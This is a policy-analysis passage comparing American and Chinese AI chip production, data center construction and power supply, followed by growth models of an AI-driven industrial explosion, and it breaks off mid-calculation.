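Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for training and running AI models) in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The American company Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, and each is far more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022 and Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much.

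The main shortage in 2026 is memory. Accelerators constantly move data between the processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026.

| Huawei accelerators in 2026 | Source of memory |
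|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

A rough calculation supports the idea that memory is scarcer than processors. A wafer has room for about 140 pieces of silicon, each 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 45%, about 63 of them would work, enough for 31 accelerators at two pieces each. Huawei would need about 48,000 wafers for 1.5 million accelerators, a fifth of what China could make in a year at 20,000 a month. The real yield is secret, and phones use some of the same wafers, but the margin is large.

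Even the estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was delivering chips with its own brand of HBM but did not name the supplier.

Estimates of how many AI accelerators Huawei makes vary widely. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, lists forecasts for that year ranging from 200,000 (the US Commerce Department's) to 400,000. Epoch AI's later estimate is twice the highest of these. McGuire, who wants to keep the export controls, also considered a scenario in which Huawei makes far more, two million accelerators in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and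 2% in 2027.

China has other suppliers besides Huawei. Chinese companies sold 1.65 million of the four million AI chips that customers in China bought in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, other Chinese companies made about half of those 1.65 million. But American companies other than Nvidia, including Google and Amazon, design accelerators too.

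China's position should improve when its memory makers expand. Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. The upper figure is twenty times Huawei's 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, though it admits that it cannot meet demand.

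Chips currently limit Chinese AI far more than electricity does. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators drew 2 kW, including cooling and networking, together they would need 3 GW. The power plants China added in 2025 can produce about 119 GW on average.

But the American lead depends on foreign factories. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and most of the HBM comes from South Korea. A war or blockade could cut off that supply much faster than American companies could replace it.

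A change in American policy could also help China more than several years of construction. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in a year than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### The fab that Wuhan never finished

VerWey's averages include only fabs that started production, so failed projects do not lengthen China's average. The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC).

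HSMC planned to invest 128 billion yuan (about $18.5 billion) in Wuhan and build China's first 7 nm fab. Its founder, Cao Shan, promised a competitor to SMIC, and the local government quickly supported him, according to the South China Morning Post reporter Zhang. Dongxihu district became the main public backer. HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a respected former TSMC executive, to run the company, and in 2019 it obtained a lithography machine from ASML.

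TechNode (2020) reported that construction at HSMC had stopped in December 2019 and that the company had not completed a single building by September 2020. On 30 July 2020 the district announced that the project could not continue because of a funding gap, and then it took over the company. Chiang called his time there a "nightmare", according to Leng's *China's semiconductor dream takes a hit*. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) reports that HSMC started dismissing its remaining employees in early 2021.

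The Chinese technology publication 36Kr investigated and blamed malpractice at the company, but found no explanation of what had happened to the billions of yuan of public money. KrASIA published the investigation in English as *Out of bargaining chips*.

HSMC got so far partly because companies only have to file their plans for a fab with the government, so no authority had to decide whether HSMC had enough money or knew how to make chips. Boyd explains that the district's officials also had career reasons not to examine the company closely. In October 2020 the NDRC warned that companies without experience, technology or skilled staff were rushing into chipmaking, and said it would hold local governments responsible for serious losses on projects they had supported.

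Democracies also have failures of this kind. In 2017 Wisconsin promised the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn about $3 billion in subsidies for a huge display factory that the company never built as planned. Wisconsin tied most of the subsidies to jobs and investment, so it paid out only a small part. The state and local governments still spent heavily on roads, land and other preparations.

Local sponsorship has also helped China, as with the memory maker CXMT in Hefei. In a takeoff, many districts would want an AI chip fab, and few could tell whether a proposed fab would succeed like CXMT or fail like HSMC.

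### Engineers and lawyers

A popular explanation of China's building speed, from the technology analyst Dan Wang's book *Breakneck* (2025), is that China is an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". According to The Irish Times's (2025) summary of his argument, China's leaders, most of them trained as engineers, have built very quickly for 40 years. American leaders have more often trained as lawyers, and Wang thinks they are better at stopping projects than finishing them.

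California voters approved money for a high-speed rail line between San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2008, the year China started building one between Beijing and Shanghai. The Chinese line opened in 2011. California plans to open its first section, in the Central Valley, in the early 2030s.

The transport data of Ansar and colleagues fit Wang's contrast, as does TSMC's trouble with American rules. The fab data fit it less well, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built fabs faster than China did, with courts that can rule against the government. Arguably, people in these countries also respect engineers and sue less than Americans do. Japan has only about one lawyer for every 2,700 people, compared with one for every 260 in the United States. But China has about one for every 1,700, so by this count it is more lawyerly than Japan. The power of courts to stop projects seems to matter more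 than the number of lawyers.

The contrast between American lawyers and Chinese engineers also does not explain changes over time well. The United States already had plenty of lawyers and strict environmental laws in the 1990s, when it built fabs as quickly as China did in the 2010s. Its builders slowed down as they lost practice, although rules may also have become more burdensome. In China, all nine members of the Communist Party's top committee in 2002 had trained as engineers. Only three of the seven chosen in 2022 had studied engineering subjects, but China still added a record amount of generating capacity in 2025. Steady orders, experienced companies and local officials' incentives explain this better than the leaders' degrees.

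Sisson (2026), in *How China Builds*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, notes that Wang's book combines several genres, including autobiography and travelogue. Wang did not set out to test his idea with statistics. His contrast helps describe how the two governments tend to approach a problem, but it can't predict how long either will take to build a fab.

Other critics object to what the contrast leaves out. The Indian news site The Wire recommends the book but says its central idea is too elegant and serves as a way to avoid class, politics and state violence. In *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, Wu finds in the book some of the enthusiasm of Lincoln Steffens, an American journalist who returned from Bolshevik Russia in 1919 and declared he had seen the future.

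The comparison with Steffens is somewhat unfair. *Empire of Engineers* (Wang 2025), an extract from the book, combines the case for learning from China with a warning about the human cost of engineering a society. The book also covers the One Child Policy and the harsh pandemic lockdowns at length. Still, the objection matters for anyone who wants to copy China's speed, because part of that speed came from treating villagers in ways that American courts would not allow. Japan's fabs suggest that a country can build quickly without doing so.

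Wang's contrast also has little bearing on AI chips, where China is furthest behind. Chinese officials can clear the site and engineers can build the fab, but ASML still can't sell them the lithography machines they need.

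## AI data centers: what site reports, satellite images and market data show

Large AI data centers are easy to see from above, so outsiders can estimate their size and construction dates without relying on company announcements. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives such estimates for 86 sites, which together hold about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Its data suggest that American companies have recently built the largest sites faster than Chinese companies, the opposite of what one would expect from how fast each country builds power plants and transmission lines.

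### Moving computing work west

In 2022 China started a programme called *dongshu xisuan*, roughly "Data in the East, Computing in the West". It designates eight regions as national computing hubs, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), which draws on research by BloombergNEF. Three are the coastal regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the other five are Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

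Under the plan, eastern data centers handle requests that need an instant answer, such as those from self-driving cars, while data storage and AI training move west. Among the remote hubs, Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia serves Beijing and Tianjin, and Guizhou serves Guangzhou, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*.

The distance from Beijing to Ulanqab adds little delay. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal takes about 3.5 milliseconds to travel the 350 km and back. This delay doesn't matter for training a model, which takes weeks.

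The programme also uses surplus wind and solar power near where it is produced. New data centers in the hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. At the average capacity factor of Chinese wind and solar, 16.4%, a data center drawing a constant 1 GW would need almost 5 GW of wind and solar capacity to meet this rule. A data center in windy Inner Mongolia would need less. Companies can also comply by buying green certificates, so a data center can meet the rule while running on coal power at night.

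More than half of the data-center capacity that Chinese developers are planning or building is in the north and north-west. BloombergNEF expects the area to overtake the established eastern cities by 2028. BloombergNEF still ranks the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai as the most competitive location because of its better connections, but high electricity prices and limits on energy use will restrict growth there.

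Forecasts of these data centers' electricity demand differ widely. BloombergNEF expects 329 TWh in 2030, or 38 GW on average. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives a possible 700 TWh, or 80 GW, which is closer to the NEA's forecast of 91 GW for all computing. China could supply any of these amounts, but planners need a better estimate to decide how many substations to build in Inner Mongolia.

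### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people that used to call itself China's potato capital, now wants to be the "capital of tokens", the fragments of words that AI models read and write. By the end of 2025 it had attracted 84 data-center projects with a planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global. CNN (2026) put the number of planned data centers at nearly 90 in October 2026. Alibaba, Huawei and Apple have facilities there, and the AI companies DeepSeek and Z.AI are building data centers of a gigawatt or more in the wider area.

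Cheap power is the main attraction. Data centers pay 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kWh, and the average temperature of 4.3°C reduces the cost of cooling. Caixin Global reports that these prices can save a 1 GW data center 5 billion yuan a year, which seems too high. Such a data center uses 8.8 billion kWh a year, so it would save that much only if the alternative were a site where power costs about 0.9 yuan per kWh, more than most large industrial customers in eastern China pay.

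Ulanqab's data centers used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier. That is an average of 0.92 GW across the whole city, while a single American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has enough power for 0.95 GW of computing hardware. Most of Ulanqab's 84 projects must therefore be small, unfinished or partly empty.

Satellite images show how one of the larger projects progressed. The Chinese data-center company VNET began clearing land in late March 2024, the month it signed its agreement with the city, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The first building was running by July 2025, 15 months later, and four were running by December. Epoch AI estimates that the four buildings can power 221 MW of computing hardware and expects the site to reach 700 MW in late 2027.

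VNET's first five buildings each took about a year to go from cleared land to operation, but four later ones on the western side of the site are on course to take about two years. VNET should have become faster with practice, so the slowdown probably has a cause other than construction skill. A chip shortage would explain it, since a company gains nothing by finishing a hall it can't fill, but VNET has not confirmed this.

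The most publicised project is the Galaxy Campus of Envision, a Chinese wind-turbine and battery company. Data Center Map lists its construction period as April 2025 to December 2027. Envision announced the opening on 6 August 2026, 16 months after the scheduled start of construction, and called the campus the world's largest single AI computing facility, according to Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026). By the company's figures, wind and solar plants connected directly to the campus supply more than 80% of its electricity, and batteries store some of the output.

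Envision says its planned campus would have 2 GW of power and room for a million chips. CNN reports that customers have booked all of the first phase and that Envision is still building the later phases. A million chips would be two thirds of the accelerators Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Other Chinese companies want those chips too, so Envision will probably need years to fill the campus unless it gets foreign chips.

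### How much AI computing each country has

About 72% of the AI computing power that manufacturers have delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips that China made itself.

The next table compares individual sites. IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware, excluding power for cooling. Epoch AI expresses a site's computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations per second.

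| Site | IT power in late 2026 (MW) | Planned (MW) | Computing power (H100 equivalents) | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 1,925 by 2028 | – | – |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | 946 | 1,531 by 2027 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 824 | – | – | – |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 221 | 700 by 2027 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 351 by 2028 | 81,000 | 476 |

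The American power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The largest site it lists by planned power capacity is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW.

The last column shows a second Chinese disadvantage. Both Chinese sites use Huawei chips and need more than twice as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing power. Cheap electricity makes up for most of this. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's lowest rates at around 5.2 US cents per kWh, so a Chinese data center pays at least 10.4 cents for the computing that Colossus 2 does with one kWh. American industrial customers pay 8 to 9 cents per kWh on average.

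The two countries are much closer in data center electricity use than in computing power. In its 2025 report on energy and AI, the IEA estimated that the United States used 45% of the world's data center electricity in 2024, and China 25%. Many of these data centers stream video or store files and contain few AI chips. The IEA expected Chinese consumption to rise by about 170% by 2030 and American consumption by about 130%.

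DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) also projects that the United States will keep a substantial lead in installed capacity through 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American cloud companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese firms. Part of this spending gap may arise because Chinese companies also use state-backed data centers, which don't appear in their own spending.

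Official Chinese figures also indicate a large American lead. In May 2026 Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) of AI computing power, about 17% of the national total, according to the consultancy Trivium China (2026). That share implies a national total of about 1,630 exaflops, which equals roughly 1.6 million H100s if officials count calculations at the usual 16-bit precision. Colossus 2 alone has about two thirds as much computing power.

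### What satellites and official totals miss

Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from the fans and chillers outside the building. It reports that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some opening dates are also estimates. For VNET's buildings, Epoch AI assumed that workers needed three months to install equipment after finishing the structure.

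Judging whether a building is full is even harder. For the next building at Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI multiplied the reported room for chips by 76%, the share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. Even in racks that are in use, the chips may be mostly idle.

Satellite estimates and official figures for Ulanqab are hard to reconcile. The city had 172 exaflops in operation in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's site alone is equivalent to about 121 exaflops at 16-bit precision, or 70% of that. Yet Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centers, and Huawei has some too. Either VNET's buildings contain fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, or the official total leaves some out.

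Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds for similar reasons, and left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

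Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which counts of sites in China leave out. DayOne, which began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, had the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s at one Malaysian site by January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice as much as VNET has in Ulanqab. Epoch AI does not identify who uses the Malaysian site.

These gaps could plausibly hide half of China's computing power. They are unlikely to hide enough to reverse a ratio of seven to one.

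### How long the sites took to build

| Site | Start | First operation | Months | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 | 139 MW after 4 months, 340 MW after 15 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 946 MW after 16 months |
| VNET Bayin | March 2024 | July 2025 | 15 | 221 MW after 20 months |
| Envision Galaxy | April 2025 | August 2026 | 16 | – |
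| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 | 170 MW after 34 months |

The dates for the xAI and Huawei sites come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger*. The start date for Envision is the scheduled month.

Colossus 1 had a head start because xAI put it in an old Electrolux factory. Colossus 2 is a better comparison, although it also has an existing building next to the land that xAI cleared. Colossus 2 added about 60 MW a month over its first 16 months. VNET averaged 11 MW a month over 20 months, and Huawei averaged 5 MW a month over 34 months.

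Other American sites have been quick too. Amazon brought nearly 500 MW online at New Carlisle within 18 months, and the first phase of Stargate Abilene took 13 to 16 months, depending on the starting date. But not every American company builds as fast as xAI. The first entry for Meta's Hyperion, a giant campus in Louisiana, is from December 2024, and Epoch AI expected no computing power there before December 2026.

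Caixin Global gives a very different comparison, with typical construction times of 6 to 12 months in China, 12 to 24 in the United States and up to 30 in Europe. It also reports that a modular data center in Ulanqab, assembled from factory-made units, can be ready in 100 days. But none of the three Chinese sites in the table opened within a year of starting. The shorter times may apply to a single building on prepared land, or to the time after the customer orders the modules. They also fit the sales pitch of Alibaba Cloud, whose representative told Caixin Global that China could export such data centers.

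The broadest comparison of countries is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. It estimates how long a typical 100 MW AI data center takes from announcement or the start of construction to first operation. The United Arab Emirates is fastest at 22 months, and the United States is second at 24. The estimates are 34 months for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany.

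They conclude that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. But their ten countries do not include China, and their build times leave out early work on land and planning. The Chinese sites in the table took 15 to 20 months, measured in a similar way, which is somewhat less than the American average. So a Chinese company can probably open its first building at least as quickly as a typical American one. But the fastest American companies are far ahead in adding hundreds of megawatts after that.

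The Carnegie researchers also calculated what delays and higher costs would do to the value of a 100 MW American data center, which is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay costs so much because the data center could earn nearly $200 million a month at the start, and its chips lose value as better ones appear. The calculation depends on uncertain forecasts of chip rental prices, but it helps explain why American developers accept expensive power if they can get it sooner, and why Ulanqab's low prices alone would not attract a developer who could open elsewhere a year earlier.

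### The electron gap

In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI argued that there was an "electron gap" between the United States and China. It wrote that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51 GW. OpenAI asked the government to aim to add 100 GW a year.

In late 2025, Goldman Sachs forecast that China would have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, more than three times what it expected all the world's data centers to need. If BloombergNEF's figure for Chinese data centers is right, that spare capacity would be about ten times their average consumption.

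American grids have much less spare capacity. Some utilities tell data-center developers that a connection will take years, and BloombergNEF has warned of effective shortfalls in some American markets by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. In China, a site can't use the national power surplus without a substation, and BloombergNEF's later research found that local supply is already a bottleneck in parts of the country, where the grid equipment takes longer to build than the data center. The Energy Connects article therefore goes too far in describing grid connection as "a non-issue in China".

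The argument's bigger weakness is that China is short of chips rather than power. The Carnegie researchers, who want democracies to stay ahead of China, conclude that China already has more than enough power for every chip it can plausibly produce. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, similarly rate China as the leader in energy but the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

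### How American developers get round the grid

Epoch AI has also disputed the American half of the argument. It argues that developers can get enough power from on-site gas plants, solar farms and flexible demand, even if the grid expands slowly. They can afford to pay extra for power because it is a small part of their costs. In the Carnegie model, electricity costs less than 5% of an American data center's revenue, while chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the initial investment.

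On-site gas has already saved a lot of time. The American sites in Epoch AI's data took an average of 13 months to start if they relied on their own power and 25 months if they relied on the grid. The Carnegie researchers used more cautious estimates of 18 and 30 months, because Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects and equipment is getting scarcer.

xAI shows how far a company can take this. Mobile gas generators arrived at Colossus 1 in June 2024, two months after work began, according to a timeline by the energy research firm Cleanview. xAI ran turbines there before it had formal air-pollution permits. For Colossus 2, it put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Local officials in China are not the only ones who let a favoured project start before the paperwork is complete.

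The Carnegie researchers doubt that on-site gas can support the largest data centers, because few contractors have experience at that scale and turbines are hard to get. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Colossus 2 partly eases the concern about experience. Epoch AI estimated that its power equipment could support about 900 MW of computing hardware by June 2026. But turbines are still scarce, and other companies may struggle to copy xAI now that it has bought or rented so many. Developers expect to use on-site power at about 30% of planned American data centers.

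Solar farms with batteries avoid the queue for turbines but need a lot of land. A solar developer told the Carnegie researchers that permits were the main obstacle. Google is building a data-center cluster in Minnesota with 1.9 GW of wind, solar and batteries beside it.

Flexible demand could in theory provide more power than either. Utilities size a grid for the few hours a year when people use the most electricity, so much of it stands idle the rest of the time. The IEA estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if these reduced their demand from the grid for 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. During those hours, a company could use batteries or its own generators, or postpone some training. The site would still need a line to the grid, and customers who need instant answers from an AI model won't want to wait until demand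 on the grid falls.

Different rules have also helped in Texas. The state's grid operator lets power plants connect before all upgrades to the wider network are complete, and orders them to reduce output when lines are full. Plants there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States.

Epoch AI's case is convincing for the next few years, because companies have already built several huge sites despite the grid's limits. It is less convincing for a takeoff. The record size of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, developers would soon use up the spare turbines and the off-peak capacity of existing grids.

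### Idle data centers in China

Chinese local governments supported data centers much as they had supported coal plants, and some of the results were similar. In March 2025, the journalist Caiwei Chen wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that, according to Chinese reports, up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many centers ran at 20% to 30% of capacity. Companies and governments had cancelled more than 100 projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

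There was a surplus and a shortage of chips at the same time because much of the idle capacity didn't suit AI companies' needs. Many local governments and inexperienced investors had bought small clusters, sometimes mixing chips that worked poorly together, or had built them far from customers. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of similar chips in one place. Meanwhile, Alibaba's data centers in Ulanqab ran out of room when demand surged in late 2023.

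China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, responded by reviewing the sector in early 2025 and barring local governments from taking part in small data-center projects, according to Reuters. Officials also planned a national network through which centers could sell their unused capacity. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers still in early construction to remove foreign AI chips. The order helps Huawei find customers but makes it harder to fill the buildings.

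By September 2026 Beijing was also requiring large projects to get national approval before construction, according to BloombergNEF, so a simple filing is no longer enough for them. The hubs have targets for how much of each facility companies must use, so local officials can now get less credit for attracting a data center that sits half empty.

Inner Mongolia still plans to expand its computing infrastructure more than tenfold. Projects in operation account for only 7.46% of the planned investment, according to Trivium China. Trivium China doubts that the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips, and concludes that Beijing is counting on Chinese factories to make enough domestic chips. It also notes that the plan may conflict with Beijing's warnings against wasteful building.

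### Local opposition in the United States

American developers worry more about local opposition than about empty buildings. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise, water use and pollution from gas turbines, and they have several ways to stop a project because most sites need local planning permission. Heatmap Pro, a data service that tracks these disputes, counted at least 25 data-center projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 GW in total.

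Another tracker, Data Center Watch, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. That total combines cancelled projects with delayed ones and uses the values developers announced.

The 4.7 GW is about 4% of DIGITIMES's 2030 forecast of 118 GW for American capacity. A developer who loses in one county can also try another, and several states welcome data centers. Opposition has therefore slowed individual projects much more than the national build-out so far.

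Opposition to data centers could become a national obstacle in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on data centers, though the Carnegie researchers think it is unlikely to take effect. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) argues that Gina Hinojosa's victory in the 2026 election for governor of Texas has added uncertainty to projects that already face delays from grid connections and environmental reviews. Texas matters more than most states because developers have moved there to avoid rules that slow projects elsewhere.

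CNN found no such public opposition in Ulanqab. The region is thinly populated, and its residents have fewer reasons to object to a data center in an industrial park than Chinese city-dwellers had to object to a nuclear fuel plant. They also have far fewer ways to stop it.

### Which shortage limits each country

One can compare the electricity that a year's new chips need with what a year's new power plants can produce.

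Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. If the United States gets 72% of it, in line with its share of deliveries since 2022, American data centers will receive the equivalent of about 16.6 million. At Colossus 2's efficiency, these need 14 GW, or 17 to 20 GW with cooling. The power plants that American developers added in 2025 can produce an average of 11.6 GW. The new chips would therefore use more power than a year's new plants can produce, even if no one else's consumption grew. The estimate leaves out chips from Google and Amazon, which would increase it, and old chips that companies switch off, which would reduce it.

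The power plants China added in 2025 can produce about forty times the electricity that Huawei's 2026 accelerators need. Other Chinese chips and smuggled ones might double or triple that demand, but it would still be far below the supply.

The tighter physical limit is therefore power in the United States and chips in China, though this varies within each country. An American developer with its own turbines may wait longer for chips than for power. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that his company's bottleneck had moved from processors to storage and then to power supply, which made Ulanqab attractive.

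Money may also start to limit American companies. Epoch AI projected that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on data centers and other long-term assets would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow more. But in a separate study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to stop the growth of the largest AI developers in the near future.

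China would still have surplus power even if its chip production grew very fast. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Today's Huawei sites run roughly 500 H100 equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the 2030 chips would need 24 to 36 GW, or up to 50 GW with cooling. The power plants China added in 2025 alone could supply more than twice that.

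## Growth models and scenarios: who could build fastest in a takeoff

In 2026 American AI companies are short of power and Chinese ones are short of chips. Both shortages could ease if AI systems learned to run the factories that make turbines, transformers and chipmaking tools. A country's output would then depend on how fast its factories could produce more factories. Estimates of that speed combine current production data with guesses about what future robots will be able to do.

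### AI-directed workers, then robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought divide an industrial explosion into three stages. They think AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace human workers, by watching workers through phone cameras, telling them what to do next and reorganising whole factories.

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
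| Better-run firms | about 3 times |
| Office workers who move to manual jobs | about 2 times |
| **Combined** | **about 10 times** |

The figure for individual workers is based on studies in which a firm's best employees produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Multiplying the three gains is optimistic, because a better-run factory still needs steel and electricity, and giving staff better advice can't raise a power plant's output tenfold. A tenfold gain is more plausible in construction and assembly, where labour is the main limit.

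Davidson and Hadshar then made two estimates of how fast robots could multiply. American manufacturers add value each year equal to a little under half the value of their buildings and machines, so they could reproduce those in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. For the second estimate, they considered a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, which pays for itself in five months. New robot factories would also take time and money to build, which raises this estimate to around a year.

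Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it took three doublings, the first three would take three years in total, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. In the final stage, the number of very small machines might double within days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can. Nobody has designed such machines, so this possibility doesn't help predict which country would lead.

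### Binder's estimate from input-output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used much more detailed data. Damon Binder, who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that companies have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He also assumes that it can operate robots, but otherwise holds technology constant.

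The US government's input-output tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Other tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder replaced human labour in these data with robots and computing, then looked for the mix of industries that could grow fastest if it reinvested everything. For every product, that mix has to satisfy:

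output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

If an economy has machines worth 100 and produces 69 a year beyond its inputs and repairs, it can grow at a rate of 0.69 a year, compounded continuously, which doubles its size in one year. Binder finds a similar rate for the whole American economy. Having to build robots hardly slows this growth, because a $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks.

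Binder finds that output would still double in well under two years with construction delays included. The first part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives the details. The table allows for delays and for costlier mining:

| | Factories at the output they could sustain in an emergency | Factories running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
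| People also consume more as the economy grows | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

These figures assume an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction, since builders use materials gradually and the last ones used wait very little for the building to be finished. Binder thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months. He cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which he says took 168 days, though Tesla told investors it took 10 months.

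Binder made rougher estimates for 18 rich countries and found similar growth rates in most of them. He told a reader who asked about China that he had found no reliable data, but expected somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production relies more on labour. If production methods matter this little, countries' growth will differ mainly because of where they start, how much they reinvest and how long they take to build.

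Natural resources would slow growth without stopping it. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. A reader objected that advanced chip production might be too complex to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, so a country could compensate for slow fabs by starting more of them. This works only if the country can buy or make the chipmaking tools, and China currently can't do either for the most advanced chips.

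### Why the first doubling takes longest

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at its maximum rate immediately. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculated how quickly the United States could shift production from consumer goods to machines while keeping living standards constant. He measured progress by energy production because every industry needs energy and its supply is slow to expand.

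| Share of output saved | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

The table shows how long energy production takes to double for the first time. Cutting the delay by half a year shortens that time by about a year and a half, more than raising savings from 30% to 50% of output does. The second doubling is much faster. With 50% savings and a half-year delay, it takes another 2.3 years.

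The calculation starts with full automation already available and investors ready to pay for it. A real transition would probably start more slowly, although companies might begin to retool before AI could do everything.

### What a construction delay costs

Delay slows growth because a half-built factory uses up materials but produces nothing. The following illustration simplifies Binder's delay equation to a single industry and is not a published forecast. If a country reinvests all its output and new capacity takes d years to start working, its growth rate g solves:

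g = r × e^(−g × d)

Here r is the growth rate without any delay. Capacity that starts working today comes from the output of d years ago, when the economy was smaller. With r = 0.69 a year, the results are:

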